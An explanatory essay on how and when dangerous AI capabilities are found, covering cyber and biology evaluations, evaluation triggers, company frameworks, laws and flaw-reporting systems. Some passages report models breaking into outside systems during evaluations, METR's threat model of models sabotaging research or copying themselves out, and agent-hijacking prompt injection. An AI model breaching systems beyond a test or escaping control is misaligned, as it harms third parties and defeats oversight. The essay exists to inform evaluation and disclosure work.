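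In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the first attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first in 3 of 10.

AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin.

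AISI did not know whether this was a new, faster trend or a one-off. It had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all of them every time, so they were too easy to show how far ahead the model was. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen sets of tests, mostly of exploit-writing, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

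Even in an area that several organisations were measuring closely, a general model improved faster than they had predicted. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, and a month later it announced a model that could do both.

### The testers were looking

Unlike author naming, this ability was discovered before general release. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February. Six weeks later the company announced the model and restricted it to selected partners. Anthropic's 15-person red team said it knew the model was different "within hours" of getting it, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Futurism's *Myth or Legend?*. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say that the model's ability to build complete attacks worried them most in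 internal testing.

The standard tests could not have shown how dangerous Mythos Preview was. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that it scored close to the maximum on nearly all of the company's existing cyber tests. On one set of 35 hacking puzzles, it solved every puzzle in every attempt, but a model that is merely good at puzzles could do the same. The testers learned how dangerous it was by asking it to find unknown flaws in real software, where it found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD.

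Anthropic also states that its Responsible Scaling Policy, which still had no threshold for cyberattacks in July, did not require it to withhold the model. The missing threshold did little harm because Anthropic was testing for cyber skills anyway.

Developers can also try to weaken a capability they consider dangerous. ITPro reports that Anthropic tried to reduce the cyber performance of Claude Opus 4.7 during training. Meanwhile, the model had become good at identifying people. It named Kelsey Piper from her unpublished drafts, and the public learned of this ability from users.

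The lesson probably applies less to cyberattack and weapons capabilities, because developers search hardest for these. But their searches don't help with a severe capability that nobody is looking for.

### Whether users would notice

For the public to learn of an ability from users, someone has to try it, the model has to succeed, the person has to realise that it succeeded, and they have to tell others. Piper did all of this in an afternoon's work or so, because she was testing her own writing and knew the right answer. (A stalker who wants to unmask a stranger cannot check the answer so easily, but people like Piper can discover the ability for everyone.)

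Dangerous abilities differ a good deal on these points:

| | Naming an author | Breaking into software | Making a biological weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt takes | One prompt | Hours or days | Weeks or months |
| The user also needs | A text by a known author | Software to attack and money for computation | A laboratory, materials and manual skill |
| To check the result, the user | Compares two names | Runs the exploit | Has to do laboratory tests |
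| Someone who succeeds | Will often say so | Will say so if they are a defender | Has strong reasons to keep quiet |

Hacking is closer to author naming than to biology, because users would probably have discovered Mythos Preview's hacking skills quickly if Anthropic had released the model without testing it. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to find a way into a program overnight and had a working exploit by morning. For many kinds of flaw, an ordinary software tool can confirm that the flaw is real. The search that found the OpenBSD flaw took about a thousand runs and cost under $20,000 in total, which a small company or a criminal gang could afford.

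### A trial in a real laboratory

Biology is the hard case for the analogy, and a randomised trial bears on it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. They gave 77 of them access to the internet and to leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

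Between June and August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a working laboratory. Their five tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus they used was harmless. Nobody gave participants instructions or told them which materials to use. The main outcome, which the researchers fixed in advance, was completing the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus.

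Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) managed this. The difference means very little, because two more successes in the first group would have reversed the order. The researchers had planned the trial assuming success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

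Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned beforehand. They estimated that access to models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so models could have cut success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. People with models also tended to get further. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of people with models than without them completed the step.

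The details matter more for the analogy than the headline figures. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents for the assembly task. People with models first requested materials sooner than those without, but their requests were right about as often. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer or ask a good follow-up question. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to think the models were less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource.

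The trial was easier than making a weapon, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. But it tested novices with four hours' training in using models, and 40% of those with access to the models never uploaded an image. A skilled biologist, a newer model or better tools could produce a different result, and Hong and colleagues say their figures may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate. The trial supports the narrower claim that ordinary beginners were unlikely to discover a weapons capability by chance in the models of mid-2025.

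Developers have trouble checking this too, because even their most intensive testing does not always produce a clear answer. In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model has reached the company's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. As a precaution, it treats Opus 5 as if it has. Opus 5 did slightly better than Mythos 5 on some automated tests related to new weapons, but Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be stronger based on other evidence. It also says it may skip more laborious studies, such as trials with human participants, for models that are not its most capable.

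### Severe capabilities found late

Making websites, working out where photos were taken and identifying who wrote a text don't reach the level of harm that safety frameworks address. The analogy to dangerous capabilities would be much stronger with a documented case of a capability that could cause severe harm and was discovered only after general release.

Finding software flaws is a partial example of the lesson carrying over to dangerous capabilities. Epoch AI looked at 21 organisations that had used Mythos Preview to secure their software. The number of serious vulnerabilities they recorded was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Some of that rise may be due to funding, since Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid to run them.

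Some evidence supports this. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, had reportedly used several AI tools on it before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The startup AISLE also claims that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, although recognising a flaw that someone else has found may be much easier than finding it.

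If Epoch AI's suspicion is right, models already on the market could do more damage than most people realised. But the capability was already known. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank IAPS, notes that models had shown sophisticated cyber skills throughout 2025, and AISI had been testing for them since 2023. People may have underestimated how far the skills went when someone spent heavily on using them.

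Another partial case is a security incident from January 2026, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 affected outside parties during a cyber evaluation. Anthropic discovered the incident in August, after an earlier scan of its transcripts had missed it. The company had released Opus 4.6 in February, so the evidence in its files went unnoticed for about six months after release. The incident only weakly supports the analogy, because it concerned what a model did in a faulty test, and people already knew that such models could hack.

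Neither case is strong, and the public record is probably a poor guide to how common such discoveries are. Piper published an article about her discovery, but someone who found that a model could help them make a weapon would be unlikely to publicize it.

### Which parts of the analogy hold

The argument about coverage still holds despite these objections. Mythos Preview's scores on the standard tests gave little indication of what it could do to real software. Its testers found out because they were already worried about this field and went beyond those tests. Testers could miss a dangerous capability in a field that nobody was worried about, much as they missed author naming.

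The expectation that ordinary users will quickly discover what a model can do holds reasonably well for hacking, but probably not for biological weapons. Slower discovery is only partly reassuring. When users find an ability within a day and talk about it, the developer learns of it quickly. But if an ability takes months of skilled work to confirm, the first people to be sure of it may be a well-funded group that intends to use it, and the developer may hear nothing from them.

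## When evaluations are run, and what sets them off

If the people who find a dangerous capability keep quiet about it, the developer has to find it through tests, so the timing of those tests matters. An *evaluation trigger* is the condition that starts a new round of tests. Developers use four kinds: an amount of training computation, a date, a release (or the start of use inside the company), and a change in how people can use a model, such as a new tool, type of input or prompting method.

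### What each trigger catches

Triggers based on computation usually count *effective computation*, which allows for better algorithms as well as more chips:

effective computation = training computation × algorithmic efficiency

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes a hypothetical period in which developers use three times as much computation and make their algorithms three times as efficient, so effective computation grows ninefold. If that took a year, effective computation would double every 3.8 months and quadruple every 7.6 months. If it grew 81-fold a year instead, both times would halve. A trigger based on effective computation therefore sets off tests more often when progress speeds up, unlike a schedule of fixed dates. It can also set off a test during training, before anyone uses the model.

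A rule that triggers retesting when effective computation grows misses improvements that need no training. Davidson and colleagues estimated that step-by-step prompting improved performance on several tasks about as much as a ninefold increase in training computation would. A developer that retested only after effective computation quadrupled would have had no reason to retest when that method appeared.

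A recent OpenAI proposal has the same weakness. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company wants developers to show they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed capability limit. OpenAI would base the limits mainly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text, together with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies.

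Scheduled evaluations catch changes that build up slowly, such as a series of small updates that would not individually justify a new test. They also give testers a reason to retest an unchanged model with methods invented since the last round. But a schedule doesn't ensure that testers try anything new, and whatever users discover between rounds comes as a surprise.

Testing at release is useful because the model is finished and has the tools users will get. Anthropic released six Opus models between 24 November 2025 and 22 September 2026, about one every two months, so testing at every release would also mean more tests than testing every six months. The weakness is that attention moves to the newest model while people keep using older ones, often with better tools and prompts than were available when the developer tested them.

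A trigger based on changes to a model or its tools fits the photo case best. OpenAI would probably have seen the improvement before users did if it had repeated its city-level GPT-4V test on o3, with finer distances, when o3 gained its image and search tools. The Frontier Model Forum notes more generally that a model can fail a test with today's tools and pass it with tools released later.

But someone has to notice the change and decide that it matters. A developer knows when it adds a web browser to its own product, but may not hear about a scaffold that someone else has written. With open weights, people can also fine-tune the model without telling anyone.

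### The first frameworks

The earliest safety frameworks set numerical thresholds for when to run evaluations. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

| Developer | Growth in effective computation that set off a test | Longest time between tests |
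|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4 times | 3 months |
| OpenAI | 2 times, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | No fixed interval |
| Google DeepMind | 6 times | 3 months of fine-tuning progress |

These multiples differ widely. The largest GPT-3 model, for example, used about 13 times as much training computation as the second largest. A developer scaling up from the smaller model to the larger would have tested three times at OpenAI's spacing (at 2, 4 and 8 times the smaller model's computation), but only once at either of the other two spacings.

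Anthropic combined its fourfold interval between tests with a sixfold safety buffer. The test's warning level was meant to be low enough that a model reaching it would still need at least a sixfold increase in effective computation to become dangerous. If the buffer held, a model just below the warning level could grow fourfold before its next test and still need at least a further 1.5-fold increase to become dangerous.

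The arithmetic is correct, but nobody knew how to build a test with a reliable sixfold margin. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to provide that margin, and that it could not confidently predict one with its methods. Better prompting could also use up the margin without any new training. If someone had applied a method after the test that improved results as much as a ninefold increase in computation, the borderline model would have passed the danger level immediately.

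The same review reported that Anthropic had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline. The company said the extra days had allowed better elicitation, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. It also disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, including step-by-step prompting, which Wei and colleagues had published more than two years earlier, in January 2022.

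### Company rules in late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced the multiples with judgements about whether a model is "significantly" more capable or whether its risks have changed. The table shows what sets off an assessment under each company's framework, and what happens if someone finds a new capability in a model that has already been released.

| Framework | What sets off an assessment | A capability found after release |
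|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | A Risk Report every 3 to 6 months; extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks | No immediate test, but the next Risk Report has to cover the model |
| OpenAI: Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | Release of a frontier model; a much more capable agent, even if only staff use it; a significant change in how an existing model is offered; an unexpected jump in an updated model | No firm duty; OpenAI says it reassesses its tests "as needed" |
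| Google DeepMind: Frontier Safety Framework 3, September 2025 | First release of a new frontier model; later versions with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance | No explicit duty if the model itself has not changed |

Anthropic introduced Risk Reports in version 3 of its policy, which took effect in February 2026. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, points out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that these reports go further than system cards because they also assess the overall level of risk. They cover every model the company offers to the public, including older models that remain available after a new release.

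A Risk Report doesn't have to include new tests. Anthropic promises to include evaluation results and other relevant evidence for each model, but it could do this by repeating old results and discussing what has happened since. It may also analyse similar models as a group. Only the release of a stronger model or a decision about an internal one triggers the extra analysis between reports. A discovery about a model already on sale, however serious, triggers neither a new report nor the extra analysis, though Anthropic could choose to act sooner.

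OpenAI's framework has the best list of changes that can set off a new assessment. Allowing customers to fine-tune a model, publishing its weights or adding significant features can each do so if the old assessment no longer reasonably applies. The framework also calls any one-time elicitation "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", and says that OpenAI watches for new elicitation methods. This is close to a rule for retesting released models when methods improve, but it sets no deadline and does not specify which discoveries would be enough to require a retest.

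These rules may soon change. In August 2026 The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that OpenAI was revising the framework. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing version to rate the Astra model "critical" for cyberattacks. OpenAI had apparently not published a replacement by the start of December.

OpenAI's assessment of Astra's capabilities also changed without a new model. In early August OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was at the critical level. After collecting more evidence and running more tests, it concluded that Astra was at that level. This happened before release, but the assessment of a released model could just as easily change after another month of testing.

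### What the law requires

| Law or code | What sets off an assessment or review | A capability found after release |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose models | Release; later, good reason to think the case for accepting the risks has been undermined; a six-monthly check on the most capable models | New assessment if it materially undermines that case |
| California's SB 53 | Release of a new or substantially modified frontier model; yearly review of the developer's framework | New test only if the developer's own framework calls for one |
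| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Broadly follows California | Depends largely on the developer's framework |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Annual audits | An audit is not in itself a new capability test |

The European rules come closest to requiring a retest. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company applies them. If OpenAI has reasonable grounds to think that its basis for accepting a model's risks no longer holds, it completes a new risk assessment and then updates the report on the model. The framework's examples are further training that changes what a model can do, new uses that increase the risk, and a serious incident. The examples do not include someone discovering that an unchanged model can help make a weapon, but the general wording would clearly cover it.

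Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It does not consider an update necessary if a model's capabilities "have not materially changed" since the last one. Read literally, this exception would excuse OpenAI from updating a report even when users have found a latent capability that its tests missed, because the model itself is the same. The duty to reassess when the basis for accepting the risks no longer holds would still apply, but only if OpenAI already knew of the discovery.

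OpenAI also skips the update if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model is considered about as safe as, or safer than, one already assessed. The first exception sensibly saves work but is awkward for users of the old model, which may remain on sale after the new one arrives.

California's law mainly requires developers to write, publish and follow their own rules. When a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a report that includes a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks. The developer's own framework determines when it retests a model. OpenAI says it may run "lighter-touch" tests when it releases an updated model or has reason to think a model's risks have materially changed. The second condition would fit a capability discovered after release well, but OpenAI can still decide not to run the tests.

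In an annual audit, as in Illinois, an auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, which outsiders otherwise have to take on trust. If the developer never promised to retest released models, the auditor has no retesting commitment to check.

### METR's objection to testing at release

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, argued in January 2025 that testing a model just before public release is too late. Its *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* compares this with crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys. It makes sense to run those tests just before sale because the products mostly endanger customers. A powerful AI model can also harm people who have never used it, while it is still inside the company.

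METR gives three ways a model could cause harm during internal use. Someone could steal the model's weights, employees could misuse the model, or the model could pursue goals its developer never intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself to computers outside the company. A test run after months of internal use cannot prevent harm during those months.

Theft is the hardest of these to undo. A company can end the risk from use by customers or staff by withdrawing the model, but the risk of theft remains for as long as the weights exist. METR compares this with dangerous pathogens, which researchers have to secure long before anyone makes a product from them.

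METR wanted developers to forecast capabilities before training and, at a minimum, to test for dangerous ones before using a model widely inside the company. It considered testing before release necessary but not sufficient. It also asked developers to be more open about unreleased models, so that the public would have time to prepare for their capabilities.

The argument looked fairly speculative in January 2025 but much less so by July 2026, when a group of OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI said it was testing the models internally with weakened refusals at the time, and that they included an unreleased model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations.

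These incidents support METR's view that public release is the wrong cutoff for evaluations, but they also complicate its advice. The models did the damage during a test, so testing earlier would only have brought the danger sooner unless the testers had also contained the models properly. A dangerous-capability evaluation is a use of the model, and often a risky one, because testers remove the model's refusals and give it tools so that they can see its full ability.

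OpenAI responded by slowing its training. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), it acknowledged that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models improve. It had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the models it meant to release next. It also held back its largest planned run while it trained and tested at a smaller scale, in effect making the results of small runs a condition for starting a big one.

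OpenAI has since added more checkpoints. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed in September that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. These reviews go at least as far as METR's minimum, but this is the company's account of its own procedures, written four months after a serious failure.

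Anthropic's 30-day rule is looser. The 30 days start when Anthropic decides that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly, and the rule covers only sabotage by AI systems and automated research. Staff could therefore use a model for some time before the decision and for up to another month before the analysis appears. (Anthropic may well test such a model earlier. The deadline is for publication.)

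### Days instead of weeks

Testing before release is also less useful when testers have too little time to do it well. In July 2026, some outside testers told Axios that developers were giving them far less time with new models than before. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some got days instead of weeks. Several groups often had to share one connection to the model, with capped usage, so they could not run large tests even in the time they had.

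A lack of time most limits the slow, expensive tests that the most dangerous capabilities tend to need. Someone could test in an afternoon whether a model can identify who wrote each of a few hundred texts. But finding an unknown flaw in well-protected software may take a thousand attempts, as it did with the OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found, and a usage cap could make that many attempts impossible before the deadline.

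Good test material is expensive too. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder cyber test based on serious, unpublished flaws. Each flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributes the short testing periods to developers giving access voluntarily. A tester who complains too much may not be invited back. This is plausible, though the pace of releases would limit testing time even if every developer were generous with access. With a new Opus model every two months, a month of outside testing for each would take up half the year.

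One answer is to give outside organisations earlier and longer access. In November OpenAI said it would give METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire "deep access" to its internal models and systems. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they may see training data, source code and *checkpoints* (copies of a model saved partway through training), depending on the work. METR's two assessments will focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

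That should relieve the time pressure, but the planned work is mostly about whether models behave as intended and whether monitoring would catch them if they did not. None of the four assignments is a broad search for capabilities nobody has listed, although OpenAI says it hopes the assessors will find failures it did not anticipate.

External reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports have more time, as Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days of receiving a report. But they review the company's reasoning and don't necessarily test the model themselves. The policy requires a full review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that can automate AI research, though the trust that oversees the company can also request one.

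### How long a capability waits

A released model's capability may become elicitable at a random time, perhaps because someone publishes a new prompting method. If the developer tests the model at regular intervals, the average wait until the next test is half the interval. For a developer that tests every six months, that is three months.

This assumes that the next test catches the capability. Suppose instead that each round catches it with probability *q*, independently of the others. The capability waits half an interval for the first round, and then a full interval for each round that misses it. The average number of misses is 1/*q* − 1, so with an interval *T*,

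average wait = *T*/2 + *T*(1/*q* − 1) = *T*(1/*q* − 1/2)

| Interval | Every round catches it | 80% of rounds | Half of rounds | One round in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5 months | 2.3 months | 4.5 months | 28.5 months |
| 6 months | 3 months | 4.5 months | 9 months | 57 months |

In much of this table, the quality of the tests affects the wait more than their frequency does. Testing every three months instead of every six halves the wait. Replacing tests that catch a capability one time in ten with tests that catch it half the time cuts the wait by more than five-sixths.

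The formula also underestimates the wait when tests are weak, because it assumes that rounds are independent, and real rounds are not. If a test suite contains nothing about naming authors, it will miss that ability in every round, and *q* is zero. The ability then goes undetected until somebody outside the schedule thinks of the test. Setting dates can shorten the time between thinking of a good test and running it, but it doesn't produce new tests.

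#### The two dated cases

Scheduled tests would not have helped with photo location. Users discovered o3's skill the day after its release, and a six-monthly test has about a 0.5% chance of falling on any particular day. Even if users had taken two weeks to notice, a scheduled test would have come first only about 8% of the time. When a capability is this easy to try, evaluators need to test for it before release to find it before users do.

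Step-by-step prompting better supports testing on fixed dates, but only if the testers know the method. A team that retested GPT-3 every six months after its announcement in May 2020 would have run three rounds (November 2020, May 2021 and November 2021) before Wei and colleagues published the method. Unless the team had invented the method itself, it would have learned nothing from those rounds about the skill that the method brings out.

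The fourth round, in May 2022, would have come four months after the paper. The testers could have corrected their earlier results then if they had kept up with research and tried the new method on old models. Repeating their old prompts would have produced the same scores as before.

A rule that triggered tests whenever a promising method appeared would have saved most of those four months. But researchers constantly publish new prompting methods, and most turn out not to matter much. A developer could try each one on a small set of tasks and start a full round of tests only if the scores changed. Scheduled tests would then be a backstop for methods that nobody had recognised as important.

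### The cost of testing again

Developers could afford to run the cheapest tests, such as the author-naming experiments of Desai and colleagues, at every release. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers can finish a comparison based mostly on automated tests within days. Testing for specific skills that experts regard as bottlenecks to an attack takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first results are worrying.

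Trials with human participants are too slow to run for every model. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, novices worked for eight weeks, about as long as the gap between two Opus releases, and planning and analysis took additional time. A developer that ran such a trial for each model would always be reporting on the previous one. The Frontier Model Forum suggests running these studies periodically to estimate the risk from current models in general, and applying the results to models with similar abilities.

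OpenAI's framework divides the work in a similar way. Before release, every covered model goes through automated tests with warning levels that OpenAI sets in advance. "Deep dives" with experts follow if the results are unclear or someone asks for them. This is a reasonable way to spend a limited budget, but it relies on the automated tests to show when a deep dive is needed, which the standard cyber tests failed to do for Mythos Preview.

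Developers could also save money by testing their newest model first. If it can't do something even with a new method, an older and weaker model probably can't either, and if it can, testers can work backwards through the older ones. This approach can miss a capability, though, because newer models aren't always better. Users found Claude Opus 4.8 worse at naming authors than Opus 4.7, so a team that had tested only the newer model might have wrongly ruled out the ability in the older one.

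#### Longer intervals

The best argument for testing less often is Anthropic's from 2024, that tight deadlines lead to poor elicitation. By the formula, if tests every three months catch a capability half the time, the average wait is 4.5 months. Tests every six months would have to catch it 80% of the time to match that. This is a large improvement but not an unrealistic one, since adding a missing technique such as step-by-step prompting can turn a failure into a clear success.

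The argument is weaker now than when Anthropic made it, because models improve faster. AISI's estimated doubling time for the length of cyber tasks, for example, has fallen from 8 months to 4.7. At the newer rate, six months brings as much progress as about ten months did before. By the same reasoning, a developer that thought a six-month interval was right at the slower rate should now want one of about three and a half months.

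A developer also doesn't have to run all its evaluations at the same pace. It could rerun automated tests that take little effort every month or whenever a notable method appears, and give its specialists six months for the difficult work. The risk of rushed elicitation is a good reason to give experts more time, but it hardly justifies delaying automated tests for six months.

Scheduling evaluations independently of launches also has an advantage. When a model can't be released until a test is finished, everyone involved has a reason to want the test over quickly. Testing a model that has been on sale for four months doesn't delay a release, so the testers can take another week if the results look odd. The disadvantage is that if the test finds a problem, people are already using the model.

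## Finding and handling capabilities after release

People who discover a capability in a released model often don't work for its developer. They have no duty to tell the developer, and may not know how. But if the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer needs to find out, because only the developer can retrain the model, filter its answers or withdraw it.

### How developers find out

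Public posts are the fastest channel for reporting newly found capabilities. OpenAI learned from a tweet that GPT-3 could make websites, and TechCrunch reported on o3's skill with photos the day after the model's release. A post also informs everyone at once. This does little extra harm when thousands of people are already trying the same thing, but if someone posts that a model can help to grow a pathogen, potential attackers find out at the same time as the developer.

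Researchers can warn developers before publishing, as Staab and colleagues and Desai and colleagues did. This takes longer, about seven months for author naming.

Developers can also search their own usage records. Most such monitoring presumably starts from known dangers, with an automated classifier flagging conversations about, say, pathogens, and staff reading the worst ones. It doesn't need the user's cooperation, an advantage that matters most for weapons. In September 2026, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that Anthropic said it had shut down several potential efforts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons.

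Finding an ability that nobody has listed requires a different kind of search. A developer could have a model summarise conversations and group similar summaries, so that a fast-growing group of requests, such as "who wrote this?", stands out. A surge would show that users believe the model is good at the task, but not whether they are right, because the records rarely contain the correct answer. The developer also has no records of conversations with a model that people have downloaded.

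The Frontier Model Forum describes incident reports as made after the event, usually by a company to a regulator. If a user finds a dangerous ability that nobody has misused yet, there is no incident to report.

### Reporting something that isn't a bug

Someone who wants to report a new ability privately has to find a form that accepts it. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 systems for reporting problems with AI. Five of them show how much they vary:

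| Where the report goes | What it accepts | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (through HackerOne) | Vulnerabilities | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| OpenAI (through Bugcrowd) | Vulnerabilities | 4 | 7 | No |
| Google's AI programme | Vulnerabilities | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | All incidents | 15 | 53 | No |
| AI Incident Database | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents | 7 | 19 | Yes |

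HackerOne and Bugcrowd are companies that run such programmes for others, and MITRE is an American research nonprofit. Longpre and colleagues define a hazard as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. This definition fits a newly found ability quite well, but none of the three developers' programmes in the table accepts hazards as such.

Many of the AI researchers interviewed did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels, or which one applied to their finding. Most forms collect only the model's name, though developers said they also needed its version and how the reporter had accessed it. Without those details, others may be unable to reproduce a capability finding, as the tests of Claude Fable 5.2 on Reddit comments showed.

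Smaller companies are often harder to reach. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' policies, found that 36% of them had no disclosure channel of any kind. Among model providers, 48% ran a disclosure programme for AI problems, compared with 17% of other vendors. So someone who finds a capability in an app built on another company's model may have no obvious place to report it.

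#### Bounties

Some developers pay people who report problems with their systems. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*, OpenAI's Security Bug Bounty rewarded reports of 409 security vulnerabilities between April 2023 and 26 March 2026, when the company added a Safety Bug Bounty. The new programme covers attacks such as hidden text that hijacks an AI agent, provided they work at least half the time.

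OpenAI's public reward programme would probably not have paid for the discovery that a model could name a text's author. According to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026), the programme rewards reports of problems that could harm users and that come with steps to fix them, and it excludes anything easy to find. Author naming is very easy to find, it mostly harms people other than the user, and nobody knows a neat fix. The programme also excludes jailbreaks (wordings that get around a model's refusals), though OpenAI sometimes runs private programmes for them on subjects such as biological risk.

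The trouble comes from the software security practice that these programmes copy, in which a researcher tells the company about a flaw privately, the company repairs it, and the researcher then publishes. This assumes that a repair exists. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, makes the assumption explicit in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, where it counts a problem as a security vulnerability only if it is plainly undesirable, could soon cause concrete harm, and has a specific and feasible technical fix. Most of the problems it finds in models' behaviour don't meet that definition.

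### Two proposals

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by more than 30 researchers including Longpre, proposes a system for reporting AI flaws. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes the main parts. People who find flaws would fill in a standard form. Companies would promise not to sue or ban people who test models in good faith. A central clearing house would pass each report to every developer concerned, because a flaw in one model often exists in others. Longpre said that people at the time either emailed a developer and heard nothing more or shamed the developer on social media.

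A year earlier, O'Brien and colleagues' *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) had proposed a scheme specifically for reporting dual-use capabilities, meaning those useful for both attack and defence. A *finder*, who might be a developer, a hired tester or an independent researcher, reports the capability to a *coordinator*, ideally inside the US government. The coordinator judges how serious it is and alerts *defenders*, such as agencies that protect power grids or companies that sell synthetic DNA.

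If a developer can't remove an ability from its model, keeping the discovery secret temporarily works better than a bug bounty because it gives other people time to prepare. A software company, for example, can patch its programs before attackers learn that a model can break into them.

O'Brien and colleagues also explain why those who discover a capability might not report it. Companies fear that a government office will leak their secrets, or that sharing results with competitors will break antitrust law. Independent researchers may commit a crime just by checking a finding, for example if they have to make a controlled drug to confirm that a model can design it.

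By late 2026, parts of both proposals existed:

| Proposal | What existed by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Standard report form | FLARE-AI, a public demo since July 2026 |
| Legal protection for testers | HackerOne's safe harbour, for companies that adopt it |
| Clearing house for all developers | FLARE-AI, delivering to a few organisations |
| Government coordinator for capabilities | Apparently none; an industry agreement covers some of the ground |
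| Common language for severity | A proposed rating for jailbreaks |
| Government testing | Voluntary US tests before release, with no duty to publish results |

FLARE-AI accepts reports of flaws, hazards and incidents, and each report has six required fields. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), who built it, say in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more without it. Companies that sign up to HackerOne's framework commit not to take legal action against good-faith researchers and to exempt them from some of their terms of service (Help Net Security, *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*, 2026). The framework doesn't protect researchers who test the models of other companies. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) still thought that researchers lacked a safe and reliable way to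 tell AI companies about jailbreaks (*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*).

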